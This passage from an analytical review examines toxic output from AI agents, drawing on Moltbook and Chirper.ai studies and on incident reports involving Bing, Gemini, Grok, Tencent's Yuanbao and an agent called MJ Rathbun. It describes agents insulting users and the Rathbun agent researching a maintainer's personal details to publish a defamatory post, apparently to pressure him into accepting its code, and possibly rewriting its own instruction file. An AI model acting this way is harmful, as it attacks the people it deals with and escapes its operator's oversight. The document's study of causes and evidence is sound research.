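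Hashemi and Macy used these agents, which had no backstory, to study social influence. They list the agents' favourite subjects, including technology, cats, food and music, but do not report how toxic the agents were. Anyone with the data could compare the number of toxic posts per thousand from agents with and without a backstory. The comparison should match agents by model and month, because a difference could otherwise come from the models. The reason these agents had no backstory also matters, since their creators may have differed from those of the other agents.

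### A reminder to consider other people's feelings

Hashemi and Macy also tested a way to reduce toxicity, which they call Chain of Social Thought. They divided 500 agents that had written toxic posts into two equal groups with similar average toxicity, then asked each agent whether it would be willing to share one of its old toxic posts again. Before asking, they reminded one group to consider how the post could affect other people's emotions. That group was 43% less willing to share the post.

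The researchers point out that they measured what the agents said they would do, not what they did. The 43% drop is also relative, so it could mean a fall from 90% to 51% or from 10% to 6%, which would have very different consequences for the site. And a model with some safety training may guess the right answer from the reminder when someone asks it about a post, then write something just as toxic the next time it picks an action from the menu.

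A stronger test would be to add the reminder to the standing instructions of half the agents, chosen at random, and count the toxic posts they write over the following weeks. A third group could get an equally long reminder about something irrelevant, such as spelling. If the reminder about feelings reduced toxic posts and the irrelevant one did not, a single sentence could prevent some toxic output without retraining or a change of persona.

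## Observation of Moltbook and the question of human steering

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, with thousands of topic boards like those on Reddit. It opened in late January 2026 and attracted far more attention than Chirper.ai, partly because some of its agents seemed to be founding religions and threatening humanity. Its agents typically run on their operators' own computers, which gives people many ways to influence what appears on the site. Much of the research is therefore about who really wrote the posts.

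### How agents join and who instructs them

An operator usually installs OpenClaw and adds Moltbook to it as a skill, a file of instructions for the agent. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the skill tells the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and follow it. These visits, the heartbeat described earlier, came about every four hours at first and every 30 minutes from February 5. Registration takes one automated request, and a person then confirms the account by email and with a post on X.

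Operators write most of the other instructions. According to *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), operators control the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs, posting rules and memory. They can also prompt the agent directly, or have a script post from its account without using a language model. In February, Moltbook added a puzzle meant to keep people from posting, but a person or a language model can solve it.

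Moltbook steers the agents too. Around March 1, Moltbook added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" to its checklist, among other changes, and posts per day fell by 48%.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, counted more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. Months earlier, the homepage had already advertised more than 2.8 million agents (*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, 2026), so most registered agents probably never post. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that most posts are short strings of code for creating or trading cryptocurrency tokens.

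### How much of the text is toxic

Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled about 394,000 posts and 2.1 million comments from the site's first 40 days. The table gives their five labels, how common each was, and how often a comment had the same label as the post above it.

| Label | Meaning | Share of all texts | Comments that match their post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral discussion | 39.2% | 61.0% |
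| Edgy | Irony or mild provocation without harm | 33.3% | 59.2% |
| Toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech or demeaning language | 3.1% | 29.8% |
| Manipulative | Fear appeals, demands for obedience, anti-human rhetoric | 17.3% | 38.9% |
| Malicious | Scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse | 7.2% | 19.9% |

The last three labels total 27.6%, but most of that is manipulation and scams. The toxic label is the closest match to the definition of toxic output used here, although some anti-human rhetoric would also qualify.

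A program assigned these labels by comparing texts with an earlier set of 44,376 labelled posts. It converted every text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then sorted the earlier posts under each label into 20 clusters. Each new text got the label of the cluster it most resembled. The earlier posts came from *Humans welcome to observe* by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to label the full set and had people label only 381 of the posts. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels about 92% of the time. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, say that two human experts labelled the earlier posts.

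The method may also confuse a text's topic with its hostility. Politics had the highest toxic share of any topic, at 35.6%, and only 0.2% of political texts were labelled safe. Jiang and colleagues found a similar toxic share among political posts (36.9%) but labelled 39.7% of them safe. It is hard to believe that agents on Moltbook so rarely made harmless remarks about politics. Politics made up only 0.3% of all texts, so it contributed little to the total toxicity. The breakdown by topic is approximate at best, because its percentages work out to about 53,000 toxic texts, while the overall count is 78,110.

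Jiang and colleagues found that 10.4% of posts from the site's first five days were toxic, but this figure depends heavily on spam. Of the 4,634 toxic posts, 3,987 appeared in the hour starting at 16:00 UTC on January 31. According to 10a Labs, in one minute of that hour an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 copies of a slogan that included the words "AI Agents United – No more humans". Half an hour later, more than 1,000 copies of a greeting appeared, with hidden instructions to upvote and follow accounts. 10a Labs thinks one operator was probably behind both.

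The hour contained about 7,500 posts. Even if every post that hour from outside these two bursts was toxic, the bursts must have included roughly 2,500 of the 3,987 toxic posts, and the true number is probably much higher. Outside that hour, only 1.8% of posts were toxic.

Jiang and colleagues instead propose that agents in a crowd enter a state of "frenzy" and lose their individual judgement. They found a strong correlation (0.77) between the number of posts in an hour and the share that were harmful. However, a flood of hostile spam raises both numbers. The correlation would be better evidence if it remained strong without the duplicate posts.

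Some other toxic posts were plainly abusive. In one, an agent mocked another as "king of braindead takes" after the other had declared itself king and demanded upvotes as pledges of loyalty.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched nine days of posts and comments for keywords. They report that 28.7% of posts were "safety-related", but this includes posts about consciousness, ethics and defending against attacks, so it isn't a rate of harm. They classed 646 posts (0.47%) as anti-human and 13,644 (9.92%) as pro-human. Hackerclaw's slogan alone should have put the anti-human count in the thousands, so either the keywords or the data must have missed most of its appearances.

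*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found an average toxicity score of 0.013 on Moltbook and 0.108 in human discussions on Reddit. Typical text on Moltbook therefore seems politer than typical text on Reddit, but the topics weren't matched, and a low average can hide a few vicious posts.

### Why the totals differ

The three studies that used similar labels are easiest to compare when the mild "edgy" category is left out.

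| Study | Texts | Method | All harmful | Toxic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts, January 27–31 | GPT-5.2 | 18.6% | 10.4% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, January 28–February 13 | A language model, with about 400 posts checked by people | 18.3% | 3.7% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.5 million posts and comments, January 27–March 9 | Similarity to the posts in the first row | 27.6% | 3.1% |

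Jiang and colleagues also give a total of about 27%, which looks similar to the figure from Zerhoudi and colleagues but includes edgy posts. With edgy posts included, the figure from Zerhoudi and colleagues would be 60.8%.

The length of each study affects its toxicity rate, because the spam on January 31 makes up a large part of a five-day sample and a small part of a longer one. If all 5,295 copies of the slogan that 10a Labs found counted as toxic, the rate among the other posts in its sample was 1.4%, close to the 1.8% that Jiang and colleagues found outside the worst hour. The 10a Labs figure may be slightly low, because a post that was both insulting and manipulative counted only as manipulative.

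Comments make up 84% of the texts in the largest study, while the other two studies include no comments. The toxicity rate also depends on whether token posts are counted. If 60% of posts were token code and 1% of all posts were toxic, 2.5% of the posts in ordinary language would be toxic.

A toxicity rate of 1% to 4% is therefore a reasonable summary of Moltbook's first weeks, and the lower end is more likely for posts once the slogan is excluded. The rate is weak evidence about current models because these studies did not track which model wrote each text.

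### Toxic comments under harmless posts

Only 29.8% of toxic comments were on toxic posts, compared with 61.0% of safe comments on safe posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that commenters often bring hostility to threads that were safe or merely edgy. But some of the other 70% of toxic comments may have been provoked. An agent's insult to a scammer, or to another agent that demanded obedience, would fall in that 70%.

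The comparison with safe comments is also misleading, because rare labels match less often by chance. If toxic comments were spread at random and 3.1% of the posts above them were toxic, about 3.1% of the comments would match. They actually match almost ten times as often as chance would predict, compared with 2.8 times for malicious comments and 1.6 times for safe ones. By this measure, toxic comments have the strongest link to their posts of any label, which supports mirroring, as did the results from Chirper.ai.

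This calculation uses the overall share of toxic texts because the study doesn't give the share of comments that were on toxic posts. The labelling method could also inflate the link, since a post and a comment on the same subject are likely to resemble the same cluster.

Hostility on Moltbook rarely had a chance to build up over a conversation. In the same data, 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. An agent that insulted another would therefore usually get no answer, unlike the agents in the simulated threads described earlier. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that direct interaction did not make agents' posts more alike and that feedback hardly changed them. The study did not measure toxicity, but its results are some evidence that agents did not gradually learn hostility from each other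 on the site.

### Signs of human direction

Activity on Moltbook peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although agents can run at any hour. Zhang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that people were operating most of the agents interactively. Part of the pattern could have a simpler explanation, which is that an agent running on someone's laptop stops when they close it. The timing shows that the agents' activity depended on people's schedules, but not that people told them what to write.

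Coordination between accounts is more convincing evidence of human steering. Zhang and colleagues found signs of it in 3,734 agents (13.7%), including numbered names, duplicate posts and activity at the same times. In the largest case, 136 accounts posted the same token code 2,411 times.

Li, who studied posting times, found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in a sample collected up to early February, and that they posted almost all of their comments on February 5. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four.

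Three of these accounts also appear in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where they wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts. One, which urged agents to break free from "human chains", scored 719,000. The accounts seem to have belonged to a bot farm, so these scores are poor evidence that ordinary agents were drawn to rebellion.

Harmful text was also concentrated in a few accounts. In the data from Zerhoudi and colleagues, ten of 30,528 accounts produced 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative and malicious texts. The most prolific wrote near-copies of the same comment. Six others had harmful text rates between 63.5% and 65.4%, as you would expect if one operator ran six copies of the same agent, though the researchers didn't test this. Concentration alone doesn't prove that a human intended the harm, because a single badly behaved agent with no posting limit could produce the same pattern.

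### What the timing study measured

Li's study is often the basis for saying that humans were behind about 54% of activity on Moltbook. The actual figure is 54.8%, and it is a share of *agents*, not of activity. It comes from this measure of how regularly an agent posts, called the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps of 4, 4.1, 3.9 and 4 hours give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.02, while gaps of 0.2, 9, 1 and 30 hours give about 1.2. Li treats agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, because they seem to follow a schedule, and those with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced.

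The longer version of the study covers 14 days and 9,838 agents with at least five posts, more than the 7,807 mentioned earlier. It classifies 15.3% of them as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The remaining 82% of the 55,932 agents in the data had too few posts to test, so the 5,387 classified as human-influenced are less than 10% of the total. Human-influenced agents posted less than half as often as autonomous ones, so their share of posts could be quite different from 54.8%.

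A high CoV is weak evidence of a human. Suppose an agent wakes at regular intervals and decides each time whether to post, with probability p. Its CoV will be:

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent would count as autonomous only if it posted on more than 75% of its visits. One that posted less often would be classed as unclear, even if no human ever steered it.

Interruptions can push a regular agent's CoV above 1. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours in early February, after the discovery of its exposed database. An agent that posted every four hours for two weeks, except during the shutdown, would have a CoV of about 1.02 and count as human-influenced, unless the calculation left out that gap. The switch from four-hour to 30-minute visits on February 5 could have a similar effect. Conversely, a spammer can appear autonomous by scheduling posts at fixed intervals.

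Li uses the shutdown to test the method. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, while the overall share in that comparison was 36.9%. This fits the idea that attentive operators returned first. But a person had to reconnect every agent, so the result doesn't show who wrote the posts. Li also reports that the share of agents with regular timing rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and explains this by saying that scheduled agents resumed before people came back, which contradicts the first explanation.

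The shutdown provides better evidence about anti-human posts, which fell from 0.43% of posts before it to 0.06% after. Li concludes that these posts depended on people to keep them going, but interest might have faded anyway, or a few prolific accounts might not have returned. The first such post came from an agent with a CoV of 0.88, which is in the unclear range, so the timing of that agent's posts doesn't show whether a person started the theme. The study is right that nobody should cite these posts as clear cases of spontaneous hostility, but it does not show that people wrote most of them.

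### Separating an agent's hostility from its operator's

Readers can't tell from a post alone whether its hostility came from the agent or the operator. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) explains that an operator's private instruction could produce any post an agent could write by itself. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit, could not separate operators from autonomous agents because its data did not include the agents' models or prompts. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) points out that people may also imitate agents or control several at once.

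A fast response can sometimes rule out a person typing or prompting at that moment. *Behind the Prompt* argues that an agent probably acted autonomously if it responded to an event faster than anyone could write an instruction. Many Moltbook comments would pass this test, since the median time to a post's first comment was 16 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' data. But a script can post just as fast, and an agent may be following a standing instruction to insult everyone it meets.

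An agent's own account of its behaviour is weak evidence of whether a person steered it. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) studies how people influence what their agents post. In it, one agent described itself as "not an independent voice", and another reported that most of its drafts never appeared. A model might write such answers whether or not they were true. If the second answer is true, someone or something chose which drafts became public.

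Full logs could show whether a model generated a post, what triggered it and everything the model had read. The history of the instruction files matters too, because some agents, including the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh, can edit their own files.

With those records, a researcher could run the same model on the same feed with and without the persona prompt. If the insults remained under neutral instructions, the cause would more likely be the model, the feed or Moltbook's own checklist. The researcher could then replace the feed and the checklist one at a time.

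Less complete data could still show whether operators or models contribute more to toxicity across the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues say their method separates harmful text that follows instructions from harmful text that models produce on their own, but the labels they describe record only topic and harm. Researchers could add each agent's owner and model. If agents with the same owner had similar toxicity rates even when they ran on different models, operators would probably be responsible for much of the difference between agents. If agents running the same model had similar rates across many unrelated owners, the hostility would more likely come from the models.

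## Incident reports from deployed chatbots and agents

An incident report usually starts with one insult that shocked somebody enough to publish it, whereas studies of Chirper.ai and Moltbook start with thousands or millions of posts. If the report is authentic, it proves that a product in everyday use can write such a thing, which an experiment can't do. Finding the cause is harder, because usually only the company or person responsible has a full record of the model's input.

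### Tay, Bing and Gemini

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it posted racist and antisemitic messages. Users had provoked it by deliberately feeding it such material, and it would repeat text on request. Tay predates today's language models, so it is mainly of historical interest.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI language model, quarrelled with users in February 2023. When one user insisted, correctly, that the year was 2023, the chatbot replied that the person had "not been a good user". Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model and that it sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. The company then limited each conversation to five turns. The users' tone may explain some of the heated exchanges, but it doesn't explain the quarrel about the year very well, because that user had only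 corrected a mistake.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a graduate student in Michigan to "please die" after a long series of homework questions about older people. The student published the conversation through Gemini's sharing link, which is better evidence than a screenshot, and the visible messages contained nothing hostile. Google called the reply nonsensical, which poorly describes a fluent message aimed at one person and doesn't identify a cause. This case is the best evidence of unprovoked abuse among these three early cases, though only Google could have checked the full input.

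### Grok's instructions in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that it sometimes did so unprompted. In one widely reported exchange, Grok made an insinuation about a Jewish-sounding surname. A user then asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

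xAI's explanation was unusually specific. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update had accidentally brought a set of old instructions back into use, and they stayed there for 16 hours. The company said it had run "ablations", tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes, and had traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and to reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and to be engaging.

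Under the line about tone, Grok was instructed to mirror the tone of posts. According to xAI, the line made Grok prioritize earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over responding responsibly. The operator's instructions and the users' posts therefore both count as provocation, since Grok was following the instructions when it copied the posts' hostile tone. This could also explain some of the replies that seemed unprompted, because a person who asked Grok a harmless question may not have noticed what others had written earlier in the thread.

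Ablations are the right kind of test because, like the paired experiments, they can change one input and keep the rest the same. But xAI did not publish how often Grok wrote antisemitic replies with and without each line. It published the new system prompt, the standing instructions that Grok receives, but outsiders can't rerun the version of Grok that failed.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had made an earlier change over the July 4 weekend, adding a line to Grok's public instructions that told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This line is not among the three that xAI blamed. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised instructions still allowed politically incorrect claims if Grok had good empirical evidence for them.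 If the praise of Hitler stopped while a version of the line remained, the line was probably not enough to cause the praise on its own. But xAI said it had also restructured the whole system, which could explain why the praise stopped.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested two other causes within days. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which shifts some of the blame to users. On July 12 he said he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's politics through the system prompt. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes him concluding that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the pretrained model.

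All three explanations could be right. Training may have given Grok the material, the old instructions may have made it more likely to use that material, and users' posts may have triggered the output. xAI officially blamed the instructions and not the model, but Musk's last comment suggests that explanation is incomplete. In the persona experiments, the same description made some models much more toxic than others. The three lines might have made a different model blunt without making it antisemitic. Researchers could estimate how much Grok's training contributed by giving several models the same lines and threads.

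### Yuanbao's insults during revisions

In January 2026, Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao insulted a user called Jianghan, who had asked it to debug and change some code. In EyeShenzhen's translation, one reply called the user annoying, complained that they wasted people's time every day and told them to get lost. According to The Star, Yuanbao also called a request "dumb" and asked, "Can't you debug it yourself?" Tencent said that neither the user nor its staff was responsible and blamed a rare model error.

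The Star also reports that the insults came twice within two hours, which is hard to explain by chance alone. If each reply had an independent one in ten million chance of being abusive, a user who sent 50 requests would receive two or more insults in about one of every 80 billion sessions. Something probably connected the two replies. If they were in the same conversation, the first insult may have remained in the model's input and made the second more likely. Or something in the requests may have raised the risk of both. Tencent could test whether the first insult contributed to the second by removing it and rerunning the conversation from just before the second.

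EyeShenzhen reports an industry analyst's guess that the model picked up offensive language from programmers' notes in its training data. The wording of the insults makes this plausible, since an impatient programmer might ask a beginner why they can't debug their own code. But the analyst offered no evidence about Tencent's data. Imitation also doesn't explain why this user was insulted when many others who asked for code presumably were not.

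Yuanbao's style may have contributed too. Zhitongcaijing (2026), a Chinese financial news service, reports that Yuanbao's replies on social platforms attracted attention in December 2025 because they were so personable that people suspected a human editor. Tencent answered that the model had produced every reply labelled as AI-generated. Instructions to write like a friend might make casual rudeness more likely as well as warmth, but no public evidence links Yuanbao's instructions to the insults. It's also unclear which model wrote the insults, because Yuanbao has offered both Tencent's Hunyuan and a model from DeepSeek.

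TechNode reports that in the February case, Yuanbao put an obscenity about a man's mother in a picture that should have carried a New Year greeting. Tencent attributed this to abnormal output during multi-turn interactions, but that does not explain why the error happened, since people regularly have long conversations with chatbots without receiving an obscenity. Tencent also did not identify which part of the system failed. In many such products, a language model writes a description and a separate image generator draws it, so the insult could come from either.

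Both incidents followed repeated requests for changes, which might have contributed. In human writing, a long series of corrections sometimes ends with someone losing patience, and a model could continue the conversation the same way. Bing's quarrels also tended to happen in longer conversations.

But it could easily be a coincidence, because people who use chatbots for code or pictures often ask for changes. If 80% of such sessions include several revisions, two unrelated errors would both follow revisions 64% of the time. Tencent could test this by running the final request many times with the earlier rounds and many times without them. If the revisions did raise the risk, they would be a cause of the insults, but they would hardly count as provocation, because asking for changes is an ordinary way to use the product.

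### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Maintainers decide which outside contributions to accept. After receiving a lot of poor AI-generated code, the project began requiring that a human who understood the code be involved in every contribution. In February 2026, an agent with the account name MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make matplotlib faster, and Shambaugh rejected it.

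The agent researched Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published the attack on its blog. The Shamblog reports that the post called him insecure and prejudiced, accused him of protecting his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as facts. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

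The immediate trigger was Shambaugh's refusal, which he describes as routine. He had turned the agent down because it was an AI, not because of a fault in the code. The agent's reply used language from human arguments about discrimination, which would have been in the model's training data.

The attack may also have been a way to get the code accepted. In the post, the agent asked readers whether "gatekeepers" should decide who gets to contribute, and public pressure can change a maintainer's mind. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, about a quarter of commenters on the controversy sided with the agent. Shambaugh says it made no other attacks, although it went on submitting code to other projects. If some of those projects also refused its code, a refusal alone was not enough to make it hostile. GitHub's public records would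 show whether any did.

#### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously, in an account reprinted by The Shamblog, and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find projects, fix bugs, submit the fixes and respond to comments, and to schedule this work itself. Later messages were mostly five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional", but left it running for six days after the attack.

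These ordinary instructions explain much of why the agent's hostility became public. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work, so it already had a reason to write about a rejected contribution. The operator had also told it not to ask, which removed the chance for a person to read the draft and stop it. Neither instruction is hostile, so a search for toxic persona prompts would miss both.

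#### The soul file

The soul file comes closer to inviting hostility. It tells the agent to have strong opinions, "call things out" and swear when the situation calls for it. It also tells the agent not to stand down and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". This last instruction is probably the most important, because it suggests that the agent could interpret a refusal as bullying and push back.

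But the file also has a rule against being an asshole and asks for "charm over cruelty". Shambaugh found it remarkably ordinary, with none of the elaborate tricks people often use to get around a model's safety training. It is a borderline case by the earlier test for personas, because whoever wrote it wasn't asking for a personal attack but could have expected arguments.

It is also unclear who wrote it. Modern Descartes' *Agents with agency* describes an agent's direct access to its own system prompt as a defining feature of this type of agent, and the soul file included text encouraging the agent to update it. A Hacker News commenter quoted the operator as assuming that some "configuration drift" had occurred after the agent joined Moltbook. An agent might read a quarrel there and add a line about standing firm to its soul file. That line would then be in its input at the start of every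 later session, so the agent would have written part of what provoked it.

The misspelling in the file's line "Your a scientific programming God!" suggests a human author, but many other lines read like a model's writing. The file includes an instruction for the agent to tell the user about any changes. Either the agent didn't do so, the operator missed or forgot the message, or there was no message because the operator had written the lines. Dated copies of the file would help settle who wrote them, but the operator shared only one version. The agent's account doesn't help, since it wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

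#### Shambaugh's estimates

The table lists the evidence behind Shambaugh's odds. He splits the first scenario by whether the operator wrote a combative soul file or the agent's edits made it combative, and he thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

| Scenario | Odds | Main evidence for it | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | Rapid research and writing; corrections only after the attack; no further attacks | Much of the account comes from an anonymous operator |
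| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could send messages at any time, waited days to come forward and gave a half-hearted apology | The operator's denial; little reason to expect that the post would attract attention |
| A human posed as an agent | 5% | No known earlier attack of this kind | Activity at regular intervals, day and night |

The timing is the best evidence against the last scenario. Shambaugh reports on The Shamblog that the agent was active for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours in, based on its GitHub records and a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann. A person could hardly have done all that by hand. Shambaugh's case for a human also cites the claim that people produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, which is a misreading of the study of posting times discussed earlier. Without that claim, the 5% estimate may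 be too high.

The timing is much less useful for determining whether the agent acted independently or followed orders. A single short message from the operator could have started the attack, and the GitHub records would look the same. The gap between 75% and 20% therefore depends heavily on whether the operator's account is true. The agent did write in a later comment that guidance about not arguing with maintainers came only after the incident. But the same comment was confused about whether the agent had deployed itself, and Shambaugh doesn't give it much weight.

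The operator's full messages would be the best evidence, but an experiment could also help. A researcher could run a copy of the agent many times on a practice project, with either this combative soul file or a neutral one, and with its code either accepted or refused. If the agent wrote attacks only when it had the combative file and its code was refused, neither factor alone would be enough to explain them. The result would still be uncertain, because the operator had switched between models and the one that wrote the original attack might respond differently from the one tested.

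### ChatGPT's swearing and an angry job interviewer

Two other reports from 2026 are less serious but show how easily people can misjudge provocation. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, from August, describes a journalist's casual chat with ChatGPT about an animated series. ChatGPT used the f-word to describe how awful a character's actions were. The journalist called this "completely unprompted", but had already written "God damn" in the conversation. ChatGPT may have matched the casual tone and used stronger language.

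The swearing wasn't abusive either, because it condemned a fictional character's behaviour and didn't insult the user. Colleagues and Reddit users had noticed the same change within a few days, so an update to the model or its instructions is more likely than a one-off accident.

In the October case, a TikTok user called The Dreadful Studio posted a video of himself or herself answering an AI job interviewer's questions in an invented language, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Footage of AI Job Interviewer Going Berserk Is Genuinely Terrifying*. The interviewer, an animated face with a voice, complained of "a string of random words" and called the conversation "an absolute waste of my time". It then suggested that the candidate might be having a breakdown or might not speak English. IBTimes UK's *Man Ragebaits AI Interviewer With Gibberish Answers and Almost Made It 'Cry'* (2026) also describes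 increasingly hostile replies.

The candidate clearly provoked the interviewer, even though invented words contain no insult. Gibberish is the same kind of provocation as a refusal, because both keep an interviewer from getting the answers it needs.

Gibberish alone does not fully explain this. In September, Tech Times UK's *AI Recruiter Falls for 'Chick Bongo' and 'Raccoon Protocols'* (2026) reported that another AI interviewer had failed to detect nonsense answers. Creative Good's *AI bots have begun showing their contempt for humans* describes an interviewer, possibly the same one, that repeated a candidate's nonsense back. The responses could differ because of the model, the instructions or how each system handled speech.

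Creative Good concludes that companies now program machines to show contempt for people, but it doesn't cite the interviewer's instructions or identify who made it. A setting for strict interviews, or a general instruction to act like a busy manager, could have made the interviewer sound contemptuous even if nobody intended it. Someone could also have built the interviewer for the video and told it to lose its temper. The video is therefore weak evidence that any employer uses an abusive AI interviewer, though it is good evidence that an AI interviewer can sound abusive.

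### The missing denominator

Nobody knows how many insults go unreported, so we can't calculate a rate from incident reports. Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day, and two of its failures made the news in early 2026. If one in four insulted users posted the insult online, and the press covered one in four of those posts, each news report would represent 16 insults. If both shares were one in 100, each report would represent 10,000.

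The same problem makes comparisons between companies unreliable. A chatbot with 100 times as many users will probably generate more incident reports even if it is safer. Press interest also changes over time. The first Yuanbao story made a second insult from the same product more newsworthy and gave other users a reason to record anything strange.

### Selection for drama

The press prefers surprising cases, and users' hostility towards chatbots is not surprising. Natalia Kopylova of the Russian site Lifehacker notes that Gemini made news by wishing death on a user, while users routinely curse at chatbots. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted their chatbots. According to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, the researchers analysed 8 million messages that users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had voluntarily shared over the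 year to September 2026.

Nearly all replies to those insults go unreported, whether polite or not. A researcher would need them, as well as the replies that went viral, to find out whether hostile users get more hostile replies. News reports will also tend to overrepresent toxicity that looks unprovoked, because an insult in reply to a request for code makes a better story than an insult in reply to another insult. Entertainers create the opposite bias when they provoke a chatbot for a video, as in the case of the job interviewer, so the overall bias is hard to estimate.

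### Screenshots and repeated stories

A screenshot may leave out earlier messages, and anyone with basic software can edit it. Even an unaltered one rarely shows the operator's instructions or anything stored in the chatbot's memory. The user in the January Yuanbao case also provided a screen recording, which is harder to fake, and Tencent accepted that the replies were real. The original post disappeared from the social network RedNote within days, but copies kept circulating.

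Several articles about one post can also look like several incidents. The Star describes the January insults as one user's experience, while TechNode mentions screenshots and recordings from multiple users. It is unclear whether the other users had the same problem or only shared the same images. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, lists one news report on the case, Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026).

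Journalists can also introduce errors. After the attack on Shambaugh, the news site Ars Technica published an article with quotations from him that an AI had invented. The site admitted this and withdrew the article. Anyone who used it to reconstruct the dispute would have been misled about Shambaugh, the one person whose behaviour might have provoked the agent.

### Companies that explain their own failures

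In the major cases, the explanation came from the companies and operators that had the most to lose from it. They also held the best evidence but published little of it.

| Case | Who held the fullest record | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 2024 | Google | A short statement, and the conversation from the student |
| Grok, 2025 | xAI | Three lines of the old instructions and the new system prompt |
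| Yuanbao, 2026 | Tencent | Short statements, and images and recordings from users |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | The operator, with parts at several model providers | The soul file, a written account and the agent's public activity |
| Job interviewer, 2026 | Whoever ran the interviewer | The candidate's video |

Companies have reason to prefer explanations that make a failure seem rare, like Tencent's "low-probability anomaly", or already fixed, like xAI's "deprecated code". Either explanation may be true, but xAI's is more useful because it identifies particular lines that others can test. The operator of MJ Rathbun had a similar incentive to describe the attack as the agent's own doing.

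Companies could provide more evidence without revealing everything about their models. For an incident like the January one, Tencent could give an outside investigator the complete input, the model version and its sampling settings. The investigator could then rerun the input 10,000 times. If the model insulted the user in 500 of those runs, something in the input would be making insults far more likely, even if the user had written nothing hostile.
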